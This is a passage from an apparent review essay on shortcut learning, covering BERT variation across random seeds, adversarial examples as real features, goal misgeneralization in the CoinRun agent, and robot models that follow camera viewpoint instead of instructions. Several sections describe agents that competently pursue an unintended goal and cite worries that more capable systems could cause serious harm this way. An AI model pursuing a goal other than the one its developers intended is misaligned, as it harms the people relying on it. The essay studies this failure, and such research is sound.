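Training tends to favour features that are simple and easy to extract, but which features a model learns also depends on the network and on chance. D'Amour and colleagues trained copies of the language model BERT, differing only in the random numbers used in training, to judge how similar two sentences are. They then measured how strongly each copy associated professions with men or women. The correlation between these associations and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the copies.

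*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) compared how two similar language models trained on the same data, BERT and RoBERTa, decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Some words hint at the answer. For example, "never" is more common in contradictions. The researchers removed such cues while keeping the meaning of the sentences, and checked whether the models' answers changed. BERT relied on nine of the ten cues tested, and RoBERTa on six. When the models judged whether reviews were positive or negative, the researchers found no cue that either relied on.

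The four-step argument is sound, but its conclusion is only about what a test score can prove. It gives no reason to assume that a model with a good score learned a shortcut instead of the intended rule.

### Features that people can't see

Some of the features that networks use are invisible to people. An adversarial example is an image changed too slightly for a person to notice, but in a way that makes a network give the wrong answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these changes often alter features that also help the network classify ordinary images. Many researchers had previously treated such errors as flaws in the network.

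They define a feature *f* as a number calculated from an image *x*, scaled so that its average is zero. With a label *y* of +1 or −1, the feature is useful if

average of *y*·*f*(*x*) > 0

It is robust if this still holds after someone makes the most damaging small change δ to every image:

average of the lowest possible *y*·*f*(*x* + δ) > 0

A feature can be useful without being robust. Ilyas and colleagues tested whether photographs contain such features. They slightly altered the pixels of a dog photograph, for example, until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, and then labelled it "cat", though people still saw a dog. They did this to a whole training set, trained a new network on the result, and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

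In one version, they chose each picture's new class at random. In another, the original class determined the new one, so every dog might be labelled "cat". The table gives accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10 and on a version of ImageNet with fewer, broader classes.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered, new class chosen at random | 63.3 | 87.9 |
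| Altered, new class set by the old one | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the strongest evidence, because a network that learned from what people can see would call every real dog a cat and score close to zero. The new networks must have learned from the tiny changes, and the patterns in those changes must also occur in ordinary photographs.

This doesn't explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues cite Nakkiran, who made some with no useful features, so a network can't learn to classify from them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" to distinguish them from those that exploit real features.

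The experiment makes it harder to call the use of an unintended cue a mistake. Standard training rewards any feature that predicts the label, whether it is a pair of ears or a pattern people can't see. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that people object to these features because of their own ideas about which images are similar. They also warn that as long as a network uses such features, an explanation of its answer can't be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network.

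But the test photographs came from the same collections as the training images, so the experiment can't show whether the invisible patterns belong to cats and dogs or to the way the photographs were made. Scanner noise also predicts disease on new X-rays from the same hospitals. As with any cue, the important questions are whether such a pattern still works where people will use the model and whether someone might tamper with it.

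### The coin at the end of the level

Agents, programs that choose a series of actions, can also learn unintended rules. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions, and training makes the ones that lead to reward more likely. The agent may learn to pursue something that merely coincided with the reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) is named for cases in which a model keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal, even though all the feedback in training was correct.

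Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns any. A program generated 100,000 levels for training, so the agent couldn't succeed by memorising a few routes. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

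Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They also calculated how often an agent that treats the coin as invisible would hit it by accident. The real agent missed the coin slightly less often. According to a follow-up study, *CoinRun* (2023), such a small advantage may come just from being better at avoiding monsters and lava. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, their agent earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible.

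An agent that had learned "run to the right" would behave the same in these levels as one that had learned "go to the wall", so Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time, so "run to the right" describes its behaviour better.

The agent also had a second part, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come and guides training. The critic's estimates were highest at the wall, and on 950 images the presence of a visible coin made no noticeable difference to them. The agent's two parts had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

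Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah and colleagues found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins elsewhere too.

Another of Langosco's experiments resembles the cue-conflict test for texture and shape. An agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The reward was correct throughout training, but the agent could earn it by following either shape or colour.

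### How far does the comparison with classifiers hold?

In both CoinRun and the image cases, a substitute matched the intended target throughout training but not in the test, and a few counterexamples in training made a large difference. Langosco and colleagues, who cite work on shortcuts and underspecification, expect agents to learn substitutes that use simpler features or give more frequent feedback than the real reward.

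Shah and colleagues list several image classifiers as cases of goal misgeneralisation. They say the pneumonia model has the goal "detect hospital" and the husky classifier has the goal "detect snow". The pneumonia model is a poor example, because it could also rank patients from the same hospital. The description fits the deliberately flawed husky classifier better.

A more basic difference is also that a classifier doesn't pursue anything. It gives one answer per image, and a wrong answer about a cow on a beach doesn't affect the next one. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, makes a long series of well-timed moves that take it past the coin.

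An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can do worse than one that does nothing. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they replaced the expert with a partner that always chose a wrong order, the agent kept following and lost more and more points, even though its inputs included its past rewards. An agent that moved at random would have done better. Classifiers can also do worse than chance, but their errors don't build on one another.

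Even for the CoinRun agent, "goal" is only a description of its behaviour. Shah and colleagues don't require the agent to represent a goal internally. Langosco and colleagues ask whether pursuit of some reward explains an agent's path better than a fixed set of reactions. They calculated this only for paths they had constructed in a small grid world. The method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the coin's old position came from a goal-directed agent, and 0.07 for a random path. They didn't apply it to the CoinRun agent, which may simply have learned to run right and jump when something is in the way.

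Both groups of researchers worry that much more capable systems could do serious harm while pursuing a wrong goal. The image cases support one part of this concern by showing that correct feedback can still teach a model the wrong thing, but they provide no evidence that a model will then pursue it skilfully. CoinRun provides some evidence of this on a small scale. However, Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they and others designed many of the known examples to go wrong, so these examples are weak evidence of how common the problem is.

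### Do larger models and more data solve the problem?

D'Amour and colleagues' results partly support the opposing view that shortcuts are a problem of small models and narrow data. The team also tested BiT, a larger network first trained on about 300 million images. BiT was 55.5% accurate on the heavily pixelated images, compared with 19.7% for ResNet-50, and was twice as accurate as ResNet-50 on ObjectNet. Newer image models also tend to rely more on shape.

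Copies of the larger network, BiT, still differed from one another. The standard deviation was 0.8 points on pixelated images and 1.9 points on images with reduced contrast, compared with 0.8 points for ResNet-50 on the reduced-contrast images. These figures probably understate the variation, because all 30 copies started from the same pretrained network and differed only in the last stage of training.

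*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes a theoretical argument about an agent that plans by predicting the results of its actions and then scoring them. Better predictions make the agent more competent, but if the scoring is wrong, they also make it better at reaching the wrong goal.

Robots provide a more direct test. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. Developers usually build it on a large model trained on pictures and text, hoping it will follow instructions in new situations.

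Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, gave such models new instructions in scenes familiar from training. Averaged over four sets of tasks, one of the models, Physical Intelligence's π0.5, completed the new task in 13.2% of runs and the old training task in 60.9%. Some of the new tasks involved unfamiliar objects, so part of the low success rate may reflect a lack of skill. But a robot that competently completes the wrong task is much more like the CoinRun agent than a classifier that fails to recognize a cow.

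Ordinary tests don't reveal whether a robot model is following its instructions or working out the task from the picture. On the standard version of the benchmark, the robot model π0.5 succeeded in 96.9% of runs with instructions and 51.7% without them. Without instructions, its success rate fell to about 10% on the tasks that all took place in the same scene, where the picture alone can't show what to do. *LangForce* (2026) reports that on another benchmark, a robot model trained without instructions succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for one trained with them.

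A large training set did not prevent shortcut learning. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, tested three models trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot recordings. Told to put a spoon on a towel, all three consistently reached for a can of cola instead. The collection included both the spoon task and the cola task, but in recordings from different laboratories.

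The collection combines many smaller ones, each with its own rooms, cameras and tasks, so the view from the camera can give away the task. Xing and colleagues calculated how strong this link is for two equally large collections with no camera views or tasks in common:

link between view and task = 4 ÷ (4 + C)

C is the total variety of views and tasks within the two collections, measured in bits. If each collection has one view and one task, C is 0 and the link is perfect, at 1. If each has four equally common views and four equally common tasks, combined freely, C is 8 and the link falls to 1/3. The formula doesn't include the number of recordings, so adding more of the same kind wouldn't change the link.

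Greater variety can even make things worse. When Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera views from two to ten but gave each task its own view, one model's success on new combinations dropped to zero. A small amount of data that broke the link between task and view helped. They trained a real robot arm on two objects, each filmed from its own viewpoint. When they swapped the viewpoints, the robot succeeded in 20% of trials. After they added recordings of a third object from both viewpoints, it succeeded in 75% and no longer used the shortcut.

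Model size did not predict which models took the shortcut. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several models on the same two tasks, each seen from its own viewpoint, and then swapped the viewpoints. Two large models, π0 and π0.5, attempted the task that matched the viewpoint in 99% and 100% of runs. SmolVLA, a much smaller model, never did, but it completed the requested task in only 10% of runs.

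Gerigk and colleagues reduced the problem by training the models so that the task was harder to infer from the images. The share of runs in which π0 followed the viewpoint fell from 99% to 0%, and its success rate rose from 0% to 48%. For π0.5, the outcome again depended on random numbers. The method worked in two of three training runs, but the third model still followed the viewpoint about 90% of the time.

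These experiments are severe tests, because each task had only one viewpoint in training and nothing contradicted the shortcut. Supporters of scale can also reply that robot data is still narrow. By Xing and colleagues' measure, the parts of Open X-Embodiment are far less varied than common image datasets. The developers of some leading robot models have largely replaced Open X-Embodiment with data in which they deliberately vary chosen conditions.

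More data helps if it breaks the correlation between a cue and the correct label, but someone has to know which cues to vary. Geirhos and colleagues warned in 2020 that simply enlarging a dataset doesn't remove shortcuts. Shah and colleagues add that some conditions, such as the absence of a pandemic or a major war, may stay the same throughout training. A model can come to depend on these conditions without anyone having thought to vary them.
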